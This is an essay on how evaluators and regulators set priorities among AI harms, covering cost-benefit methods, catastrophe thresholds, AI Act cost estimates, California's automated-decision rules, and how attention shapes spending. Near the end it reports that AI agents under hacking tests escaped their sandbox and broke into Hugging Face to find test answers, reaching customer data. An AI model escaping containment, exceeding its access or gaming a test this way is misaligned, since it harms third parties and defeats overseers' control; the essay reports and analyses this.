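For deaths, analysts use the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to preventing one expected death. They estimate it from surveys or from the extra pay people want for dangerous jobs. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) explain in *Pricing the Priceless* that if people will pay $6.30 each to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $6.3 million. The official figure rises with prices and incomes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) now puts it at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012.

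Analysts give less weight to harms in the future, which they discount with this formula:

present value = future value ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Preventing a death 30 years from now is worth about $5.9 million today at a yearly discount rate of 3 per cent, but only $1.9 million at 7 per cent. Deaths from a cancer that takes decades to develop therefore count for much less than the same number of deaths from car crashes.

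Analysts usually value everyone's life equally, but some have tried giving certain victims more weight. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at about $26 million, twice the adult figure, as a check on its main estimates. It withdrew the guidance in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The Commission objected that the evidence came from only four studies, including surveys of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that none of the studies dealt with product safety. It also thought it arbitrary for a person's value to halve at 18, and worried that the higher figure would look like a way to exaggerate the benefits of its rules. It added that it could still prioritize children as a matter of policy. An AI evaluator could likewise test chatbots for teenagers first, without claiming that a teenager's life is worth more.

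Some harms, such as lost privacy or dignity, have no price. Analysts who can't put a value on them usually describe them in words beside the monetary total, so a reader who looks only at the total will count them as zero.

### Whether pricing cures neglect or causes it

Cass Sunstein sees cost-benefit analysis as a remedy for availability cascades. His *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* argues that the best justification for the method is psychological. Officials who have to write down the size of a danger and the cost of reducing it should find it harder to overlook the costs of a precaution or to consider each danger in isolation.

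Other supporters said the method would save lives. Heinzerling and Ackerman, an environmental lawyer and an economist who oppose it, describe a study concluding that the United States could save up to 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost by choosing the cheapest ways of saving them. John Graham, then the White House's head of regulatory review, called the existing pattern "statistical murder." Heinzerling and Ackerman reply that such claims relied on misleading lists of expensive rules. One widely cited study included pollution controls at paper mills that cost up to $99 billion for each year of life saved, but the government had never proposed any of the controls that Heinzerling and Ackerman quote from the study.

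They object mainly to the method itself. They think its prices for life and nature are implausible, that discounting trivialises future harm, that adding everything up leaves out fairness, and that the calculations are too complicated and too full of value judgments to be objective or transparent. Like Slovic, they think equal risks can deserve different priorities, and they would deal with arsenic in drinking water before an equal risk from skiing.

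They also distinguish what people buy from what they would vote for. The philosopher Mark Sagoff found that his students opposed a ski resort in a nearby wilderness but would have skied there if it were built. An analyst who looked only at what the students would pay for lift tickets would misjudge their view of the wilderness. Similarly, millions of people may use a free chatbot that collects their data and still want a law to limit what it collects.

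Sunstein's psychological argument supports counting harms more strongly than it supports pricing them. If officials overestimate how many people a waste dump has killed, an accurate count will correct them without anyone having to price a death. But evaluators with a fixed budget still have to choose between harms. If they refuse to price discrimination, they still give it some weight by how many tests they run for it, and a published price at least gives critics something to dispute. Heinzerling and Ackerman's warning applies mainly when analysts price only some of the harms and then treat the total as if it covered all of them.

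### When a rare catastrophe dominates the sum

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that rare, enormous harms can overwhelm everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. His argument concerns "fat tails", where the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. Scientists have so little evidence about extreme warming that they can't rule out very bad outcomes, and this uncertainty itself makes the tail fatter. Each further loss also hurts people more as they get poorer. Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, these two effects together make the expected loss infinite.

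A simplified example in money shows how much the tail matters. Suppose a certain kind of accident always costs at least $1 billion, and that the probability of its costing more than *x* billion dollars is:

P(loss > x) = 1 ÷ xᵅ

The exponent α sets how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. One accident in a million costs more than $1 trillion if α is 2, compared with one in a thousand if α is 1. The table shows how much each size of loss adds to the expected cost of one accident.

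| Size of loss | Added to expected cost if α = 2 | Added if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.3 billion |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $180 million | $2.3 billion |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | $18 million | $2.3 billion |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | $1.8 million | $2.3 billion |

An analyst could ignore the largest accidents and hardly change the total if the tail is thinner, but with the fatter tail every row adds the same amount, so the total grows for as long as the analyst adds rows. The analyst may not be able to tell from past accidents which tail is right, because even with the fatter one there is a 59 per cent chance that none of the first five accidents will cost more than $10 billion.

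The economist William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions. Taken literally, it implies that society should spend almost any amount to remove a tiny chance of total ruin, which nobody does. Robert Pindyck, another economist, argued that the result no longer holds if the harm from losing everything is finite, and that a thin tail can also justify heavy spending. Weitzman accepted that an analyst has to limit the loss, for example by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, but showed that the answer then depends heavily on the limit.

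Sunstein (2013), in *The real world of cost-benefit analysis*, says officials seldom need to settle such questions in everyday practice. Rules for the most advanced AI models are an exception, because their main purpose is to prevent catastrophe. Weitzman's argument gives evaluators good reason to test for loss of control or engineered pandemics even if they think both unlikely. It helps much less in choosing between them, since both may have fat tails. Ian Martin and Pindyck later showed that society can't judge measures against several catastrophes one at a time, because paying to prevent one leaves less for the others.

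### The prices implied by catastrophe thresholds

When a law or a survey treats a number of deaths and a sum of money as equally serious, dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied price per death. The figures for OpenAI are rough because its framework gives only orders of magnitude.

| Threshold | People | Money | Implied price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi scale, "catastrophic" | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
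| SB 53, earlier version | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, as enacted | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's framework, "severe" | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |

The current US value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, falls between the values implied by the two versions of SB 53. At that value, $1 billion corresponds to about 70 deaths. The Delphi scale is much further from the US figure. It puts a $100 billion loss on the same level as a million deaths, but at $14.2 million per death, that loss corresponds to only about 7,000.

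The Delphi scale also implies a different dollar value per casualty at different levels. "Substantial" harm starts at one casualty or $1 million, and "severe" harm at about 100 casualties or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per casualty. At the catastrophic level the figure falls to $100,000, which makes it easier for financial losses to qualify, relative to casualties, than at the lower levels. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that experts may have focused on one kind, such as financial loss, if it was easy to quantify.

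These prices are only loosely implied, because the thresholds are separate tests joined by "or", and harms under one can't be added to harms under the other. Suppose an AI-assisted attack killed 40 people and destroyed property worth $900 million. At the official value of life, the total harm would be nearly $1.5 billion, but the attack would meet neither of SB 53's thresholds. An attack that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody would meet one of them. SB 53 also counts a serious injury the same as a death, so $20 million is a price per victim. Its drafters may simply have picked two round numbers, each to cover the kind of event they had in mind.

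Size alone does not make a risk catastrophic under SB 53. In AGORA's text of the law, the harm must come from a single incident in which an advanced model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
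- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, as well as risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Suppose a biased lending model wrongly cost 100,000 people $20,000 each. The $2 billion in damage would fall outside the definition because it would come from many separate decisions, and because biased lending is not one of the three kinds of conduct the definition covers.

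By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of advanced models and their developers. The law does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion could stay the same while the companies they apply to change.

### The €31 billion estimate for the AI Act

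Disputes over the economics of AI rules have mostly been about compliance costs, which are easier to price than the harms the rules might prevent. In July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank.

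The estimate drew on a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) did for the Commission with two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. CEPS said in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its figures. The study put compliance costs at up to 17 per cent of spending on an AI system, and CEPS thought Mueller had probably applied that percentage to all investment in AI. The Act's main duties covered only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 per cent of the total. That correction alone reduces €31 billion to about €3 billion. The true cost should be lower still, because the 17 per cent assumed that a company was not already doing any of the required work, such as checking its system for accuracy.

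Mueller had also warned that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS thought this figure came from adding €330,000, the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, to €71,400 for a year's maintenance. A company that already had such a system would pay less.

CEPS was right that Mueller's total was far too high for the law the Commission had proposed, but its own figure depends on a guess about how many systems are high-risk. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of systems to be, which would put the cost at about €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion before allowing for work that companies already did. CEPS accepted that other researchers could reasonably challenge its assumptions.

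Both sides had an interest in the result. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) told readers to check who sat on the boards of such think tanks before trusting their reports. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, a separate analysis that also criticised the Commission's figures, called the Center for Data Innovation a "high-profile US lobbyist". CEPS was defending its own work, which the Commission had paid for. The Commission also dismissed Mueller's estimate as "flawed", according to Tech Monitor. But CEPS also has large technology companies among its members, so membership money doesn't predict which side a think tank will take.

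Neither figure includes the harm that the Act might prevent. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a summary of Mueller's report, mentions other costs that the estimate left out, such as entrepreneurs moving abroad. An estimate of how many people would avoid unfair rejection by a hiring tool could have shifted the balance in the Act's favor, but it would not have changed either side's total for compliance costs.

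The €31 billion figure was still being used after the rebuttal. In March 2026, while EU institutions were considering a delay to the rules on high-risk systems, it appeared in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article by the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). The article also repeated the claim that compliance costs could cut AI investment by 20 per cent. Further down, it gave the association's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year, which comes to about half the headline figure over five years.

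Bonefeld-Dahl wanted lighter rules for AI in machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, arguing that existing safety laws already covered these products and that there was no evidence of harm to justify more. One manufacturer had developed a camera to tell people from animals, because animals kept setting off the safety barriers around its machines at night. It abandoned the project after assessing what the AI Act would require. That is a real loss, but someone might still want such a camera tested, since one that mistook a worker for an animal could leave a dangerous machine running. Bonefeld-Dahl also asked for a general postponement of the Act's deadlines. That would also delay checks on other high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, which the argument about existing product-safety laws doesn't cover.

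### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency estimated the cost of its own draft rules and then cut them back. The draft required businesses to notify people when using automated technology to make important decisions about them and, in many cases, to let them opt out. It also required some businesses to audit their cybersecurity and assess the risks of using personal data. Economists from a Berkeley consultancy and California State University, Sacramento, prepared the official estimate, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024).

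The first-year costs below come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024).

| Part of the package | First-year cost | Benefit with a price |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | Less cybercrime |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | None |
| Updates to existing rules | $369 million | None |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | Less cybercrime |

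The agency expected consumers to suffer less discrimination and have more control over their data, but said it could not find good enough information to price these benefits. In the published totals, the rules on automated decisions therefore had a large cost and no benefit. Dropping the rules could only improve these totals, however much discrimination they would have prevented, which is the problem Heinzerling and Ackerman warned about.

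The benefits that did have a dollar value were badly exaggerated. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, written for the California Chamber of Commerce, found that the economists had miscalculated the growth of cybercrime by dividing the total growth over several years by the number of years and then compounding the result. If losses rise from $100 to $400 in two years, this method gives growth of 150 per cent a year, which compounds to $625. The correct rate is 100 per cent. With correct rates, projected losses to California businesses in 2036 fell from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

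The Chamber opposed the rules and had reason to look for such an error, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Genest and Williams also argued that the economists had left out many continuing costs, such as paying staff to make decisions for customers who opted out. This criticism is fair, though they gave no detailed estimate. The California Department of Finance (2024) accepted most of the method but questioned other results, including a projected rise of nearly 36 per cent in statewide investment by 2036.

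The Chamber sometimes relied on the agency's figures, though it treated them as unreliable elsewhere. Its campaign page, *California Privacy Protection Agency’s Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation*, warned of $14 billion in costs and more than 100,000 lost jobs "by CPPA's own estimates." Those estimates also showed employment 241,000 higher by 2036, a gain that depended on the exaggerated savings from reduced cybercrime.

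In May 2025 the agency's board unanimously approved a much narrower draft. Staff estimated that it would cut the first-year cost of the rules on automated decisions from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90 per cent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway*. The table shows what changed, based on the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) and, for the definition of automated decisions, a summary by Metaverse Law.

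| Subject | Earlier draft | Narrowed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used in important decisions | Covered if they substantially helped a person decide | Covered only if they substantially replace human decision-making |
| Profiling for behavioural advertising | Needed a risk assessment | No longer needs one in itself |
| Profiling in public places | Needed a risk assessment | Needs one only for certain processing in "sensitive locations" |
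| Profiling of workers, job applicants and students | Needed a risk assessment | Needs one for certain processing based on systematic observation |
| Deepfakes and generative models | Named in the rules on risk assessments | References removed |

Discrimination lost the most coverage through the change in the first row. Suppose a tool ranks 500 job applicants and a manager interviews the top 20. The employer could say that the tool only gives advice, even if the manager never looks at the other 480. The change to advertising has less effect than it first appears, because selling or sharing personal information still triggers a risk assessment, as IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* explains. The gap mainly concerns companies that target advertisements with data they collected themselves.

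The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* gives a final estimate of $4.8 billion in costs and $282 billion in benefits over ten years. Reduced cybercrime is still the only benefit with a dollar value, which grows from $1.0 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037, or about 69 per cent a year. The gradual introduction of the audits explains part of that growth, but such a steep rise is hard to believe after Genest and Williams's criticism. The agency also said that the benefits it could not price were much more significant than the costs it could not price. If so, both the original and final estimates left out the most important part of the comparison.

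There is better evidence of pressure here than in the drafting of the EU code. Business groups, state legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom publicly urged the agency to scale back its draft rules, and its former director, Ashkan Soltani, said businesses and their representatives had sent 90 per cent of the comments on an early draft. Nearly 30 unions and campaign groups wrote in favour of strong rules. About a week later, Newsom wrote to the agency, arguing that the draft exceeded the powers voters had given it in 2020. Two leaders whom observers considered pro-consumer had also recently left the agency.

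Newsom made a legal argument, and elected politicians may have their own reasons to object to an agency's rules, so the pressure did not come only from the companies that stood to save money. Carpenter and Moss would also require a critic to show that the retreat harmed the public. The agency's figures can't establish whether it did, because they include what businesses saved when the agency removed advisory hiring tools from the rules, but not what rejected applicants lost.

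## Statistics and experiments on public attention and priorities

To find out whether effort follows harm or attention, researchers have to measure effort and harm separately. Good figures on AI harm are scarce, but American researchers have compared effort with harm for pollution, safety rules and disease.

### Pollution

*Unfinished Business* (1987), a report by officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), compared environmental problems by risk. According to a later summary by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, many problems that the officials thought fairly low in risk, such as contamination from hazardous waste sites, were getting a great deal of public attention and federal money. Indoor air pollution and pesticides, which the officials thought riskier, were getting far less.

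The officials also looked at opinion polls. The table follows the summary in Environmental Research Foundation's *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #16*.

| Public concern | Problems |
|---|---|
| High | Chemical waste disposal; water pollution; chemical plant accidents; air pollution from chemical plants |
| Medium | Oil spills; workers' exposure to chemicals; pesticides; contaminated drinking water |
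| Low | Indoor air pollution; consumer products; global warming |

The EPA's programmes matched the polls more closely than they matched the officials' view of the risks. Public opinion may not be the only reason. GAO pointed out that the agency took its powers from about a dozen laws with different standards, which left it little freedom to move money towards the largest risks. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, also blamed political pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data.

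Laws can also preserve priorities set by past public attention. Congress passed the Superfund law after the alarm over Love Canal, and seven years later the EPA still had to spend money on waste sites, whatever its staff thought of the risk. A compulsory list of AI tests could have the same effect if legislators wrote it during a scare and then didn't revise it.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The data were so poor that the officials' ranking was more informed opinion than measurement. A problem can also rank low because the agency already spends heavily on it, so a low rank does not show that the spending should be cut. For example, a city may have few deaths from fire because it has an excellent fire service.

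### The price of a year of life

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 ways of saving lives in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical treatments, $48,000 for measures against injuries, and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances, almost 150 times the medical figure. Tammy Tengs and John Graham later produced the estimate of 60,000 lives a year that supporters of cost-benefit analysis cite.

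These figures fit the theory that people will pay more to prevent dreaded harms, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Heinzerling and Ackerman noted that they include controls the government had never proposed, and a control that nobody adopted costs nothing and takes no money from hospitals. If regulators rejected some of the others as too expensive, their presence on the list would show that officials paid attention to cost.

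Some of the examples are also doubtful. An article from NCPA, an American free-market think tank, describes the work with Graham and reports that seat belts on 3 per cent of school buses would cost $1.6 million a year and save one child's life a year, but it also puts the cost at $2.8 million per year of life saved. Those numbers can't all be right, because a child who survives will normally live for decades, so each year of life would cost far less than $1.6 million.

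The gap between medicine and toxin control is so large that it could remain even if there were many errors. The estimate of 60,000 lives is less certain because it depends on which measures the government had actually funded.

### Medical research and the patients who campaign for it

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, allows a cleaner comparison because it publishes its spending on each disease. Gross, Anderson and Powe compared its 1996 spending with several measures of disease burden. The number of healthy years lost to early death or disability was the best predictor, explaining 39 per cent of the variation in funding.

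Spending followed harm to some extent. But AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia got relatively generous funding whichever measure was used to predict it, while chronic lung disease, conditions around birth and peptic ulcers got relatively little. For many other diseases, whether funding seemed generous depended on the measure. For example, a disease that kills few people but disables many looks overfunded when only deaths are counted.

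A large disease burden does not always justify more research. By 1996 doctors could cure most peptic ulcers with antibiotics, so another million dollars for ulcer research might have achieved more if spent elsewhere. Similarly, one more test for a serious AI harm may prevent very little of that harm.

More recently, Carter and Gevorkian (2024) found that disease burden explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in NIH funding across 27 diseases, and less than 10 per cent when they left out HIV/AIDS. They attribute a recent decline in the relationship between burden and funding to new money for Alzheimer's disease. Some of the difference from the earlier 39 per cent probably comes from the choice of diseases and methods, so the two figures shouldn't be read as a trend.

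Campaigning explains part of the mismatch. The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best studied 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007 for *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012). Diseases with strong patient organisations received millions of dollars more, according to Medical Xpress' *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012). In a press release quoted by Healio (2012), Best said lung cancer and liver disease lost out because of stigma. Pancreatic cancer lost out because its patients often die too soon after diagnosis to tell their stories.

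The campaigns also led policymakers to see patients as the people research grants were for. Campaigners encouraged the use of figures that compare different diseases on one scale. Critics now use the numbers this helped to produce to object to the way the campaigns shifted money towards well-organised patients.

Best (2019), in *Budget Battles*, found that lobbying by disease groups rarely became a zero-sum contest, and that it worked best while the NIH budget was growing. But an AI testing team with twelve staff and six weeks until release has to take any extra week it spends on one harm from the time it has for the others.

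Best's study follows the same diseases over many years, so it is more convincing than data from a single point in time. But a campaign's effect is still hard to separate from the effect of whatever prompted it. Patients may organise when scientists make a promising discovery, and the discovery might have attracted money without them. Similarly, *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* links lobbying for rare diseases to greater political support, but politicians may already have been sympathetic to the groups that lobbied them.

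### Storms, famines and the Olympic Games

Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, found a way around this problem. They begin with two storms in India, the first of which killed 250 people in 1998 and affected 40,000. American television covered it, the US ambassador declared a disaster two days later, and the victims got relief. The second storm, in May 1999, killed 278 people and affected the same number. A student shot six classmates near Atlanta that day. Television covered the shooting instead of the storm, and the storm's victims got no American relief.

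Eisensee and Strömberg collected records of 5,212 natural disasters that struck 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The main US relief office helped in about a fifth of them, and the evening news covered about a tenth.

Simply comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would not show whether coverage increases relief, because the two could rise together even if coverage had no effect. Worse disasters get more of both, and a death toll measures only part of how bad a disaster is. Officials who have already decided to help may also tip off reporters.

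The researchers needed something that affected coverage of a disaster but had no connection with the disaster itself. They used the Olympic Games, whose dates organisers fix years in advance, and a measure of how busy the news was. This measure was the number of minutes American networks gave to their top three items each day, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. The Games don't make a disaster elsewhere less deadly, so if victims get less relief during them, lack of attention is the likely reason.

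The calculation, in its simplest form, is:

effect of coverage on relief = change in the chance of relief ÷ change in the chance of coverage

When the top three news items ran 2.4 minutes longer, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by about 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by about 3. So about three quarters of the disasters that lost coverage because the news was busy also lost relief. A fuller estimate, which also uses the Olympics and allows for the numbers killed and affected, is that coverage raises the chance of relief by 68 percentage points. The standard error is 25, so the true effect could plausibly be as low as 20 points or close to 100.

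That estimate applies only to borderline disasters, whose coverage depends on how much other news there is. Whatever else is in the news, a huge earthquake gets relief and a small landslide doesn't. Across all disasters, the researchers think coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points. Even so, a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

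The method fails if the Olympics affect relief other than through news coverage, for instance by distracting the officials who decide. Eisensee and Strömberg removed the four most politically charged Games, and the result hardly changed. When they dropped the busiest third of each year's news, the estimated effect of coverage stayed about the same but was less precise. They also found no significant relationship between how busy the news was and how many people the disasters killed or affected.

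The study measures whether the office gave any relief, not how much. The amount could be small, since an ambassador's declaration released only up to $25,000 at first. The researchers also can't tell whether officials were responding to voters' letters, seeking good publicity or treating coverage as a sign of what the public cared about.

Television also covered some kinds of disaster more readily than others. A food shortage had to kill about 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Famines develop slowly and offer fewer dramatic pictures. An AI harm that builds up over months, such as dependence on a chatbot, has the same disadvantage compared with a cyberattack.

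Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparation, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021). They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of damage. Testing an AI system before its release is a form of preparation, so a minister who pays for it may get little credit when nothing goes wrong.

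### Warnings about extinction and concern about present harms

Some critics of the AI debate think that attention to extinction draws attention away from bias and misinformation, much as the Olympics drew it away from floods. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

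Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. All participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

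The warnings made readers more likely to think AI capable of causing a catastrophe, raising their ratings by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment. But concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses. The third experiment, which had more participants, found a rise of 0.11 points that could easily have been chance. Together, the experiments are good evidence against a large immediate effect on opinion, but they don't rule out a small one.

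Hoes and Gilardi measured opinion, not budgets or testing effort. People can worry about extinction and biased hiring at once, but an institute has to divide its evaluators' time between them. Participants in the third experiment rated each risk separately, so they could express more concern about one without expressing less about another. The experiments also tested one short exposure to warnings, whereas ministers and funders have read such warnings for years.

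The UK institute could therefore have dropped bias partly because of attention to catastrophe, even if no member of the public became less worried about bias. To test this directly, a researcher would need records of the hours evaluators spent on each harm, and an event that changed attention to AI risks without changing the risks themselves. Eisensee and Strömberg's measure of busy news could help identify such an event, but few testing organisations publish the hours.

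### Grok's sexualised images

Without such records, the best available evidence for AI comes from following particular incidents to the rules or lawsuits that came after them.

In late 2025, users of the social platform X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs, including children. The research group AI Forensics examined images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women.

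Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, according to Ofcom (2026). The investigation was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok service for producing such images because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover it (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

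In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) linked the decision to the global outrage over Grok. The ban became law in July through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and has applied since 2 December.

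This harm was well known before Grok. In 2024 the EU had already told its member states to criminalize sharing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The AI Act, passed the same year, banned several other practices but not the systems that make these images. Legislators could have closed that gap then, but they did so two years later, within about six months of the Grok scandal, which made the harm more widespread and linked it to a famous name.

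The ban also gives developers a reason to test. It covers any system that could foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lacks adequate safeguards, even if the developer never intended that use. A developer that hasn't tried to misuse its own image generator will struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. The regulation also protects legitimate testing for child abuse material, which evaluators might otherwise avoid for fear of prosecution.

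The same regulation that moved one harm up the list also delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including those for hiring tools. The Grok scandal does not explain the delay, which had separate causes such as late technical standards, but no comparable scandal about a hiring tool made the delay politically awkward. However, the regulation also lets more developers use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias.

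### Deaths linked to companion chatbots

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his suicide.

In September 2025, within weeks of the second lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission responded by ordering seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. In October California passed SB 243, in force since January 2026. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and to remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Lawsuits have continued, and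 in June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI for allegedly concealing serious risks of ChatGPT (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

Regulators had some warning. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted Replika, another companion chatbot, partly because of the danger to children and emotionally fragile people. A month later a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks talking to a chatbot about climate change. But nobody had measured how often such conversations went wrong. Rauh and colleagues found few evaluations of harm to human autonomy by the end of 2023, and hardly any studies of people using a system over time.

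The deaths therefore drew attention to a harm that researchers had noticed but barely tested for. They don't show how common the harm is, because a lawsuit gives one side's account of a death, and some of the millions of teenagers who use chatbots would have died by suicide anyway. Deciding how much testing the harm deserves requires comparing similar teenagers who do and don't use chatbots.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

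In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. The models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and, according to KQED, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

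In August, fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama issued a subpoena. California began its own investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

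California sued under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Its law on advanced AI, SB 53, was already in force, but the reported harm was far below the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that make a risk catastrophic under that law.

There is evidence that the danger was known beforehand. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. If many of these incidents happened before July, OpenAI had ample warning. The attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, which may be a fair complaint but also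 implies that the industry knew about the problem.

Unlike sexual deepfakes or dependence on chatbots, this harm was already a high official priority. Cyber offence and loss of control were both on the EU code's compulsory list, and the UK institute had been testing for them for years. The break-in happened during a test of hacking ability. The safety of running such tests had received less attention, and none of the usual harm categories covers it well.

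### Whether a visible incident is useful information

It can be sensible to change priorities after an incident, because incidents reveal how likely a harm is. Suppose an evaluator had thought there was a 90 per cent chance that serious break-ins by AI agents were rare, with a 1 per cent chance of one each year, and a 10 per cent chance that they were common, with a 50 per cent chance each year. The overall chance of a break-in in any year would be:

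0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

If a break-in then happens in the first year, Bayes' rule raises the probability that break-ins are common from 10 per cent to about 85 per cent, and the estimated chance of another next year rises to about 43 per cent. The incident has multiplied the expected harm by seven, so an evaluator would be wrong to ignore it.

This defence is strongest for new harms, because when thousands of cases are already on record, one more reveals very little, however widely newspapers report it. The defence therefore justifies a large change of priorities better after the Hugging Face break-in than after the Grok scandal, where legislators already knew what such systems could do. The Grok scandal did still reveal something new, both in the number of images and in the fact that a major platform had made the tool available to millions of people.

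Attention can also vary when the information stays the same. The two Indian storms were almost equally severe, but officials responded to only one. An AI incident reported during an election may get less official attention than an identical one reported in a slow news month, although it is equally strong evidence of the risk.

News coverage is also a better guide to severity within one kind of harm than between kinds. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed disaster coverage in 466 news sources from 123 countries. Coverage of foreign disasters was strongly related to the number of deaths, but earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got much more coverage than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. If AI news follows the same pattern, an evaluator could reasonably use it to judge which of two cyberattacks was worse, but not whether cyberattacks are worse than biased hiring.

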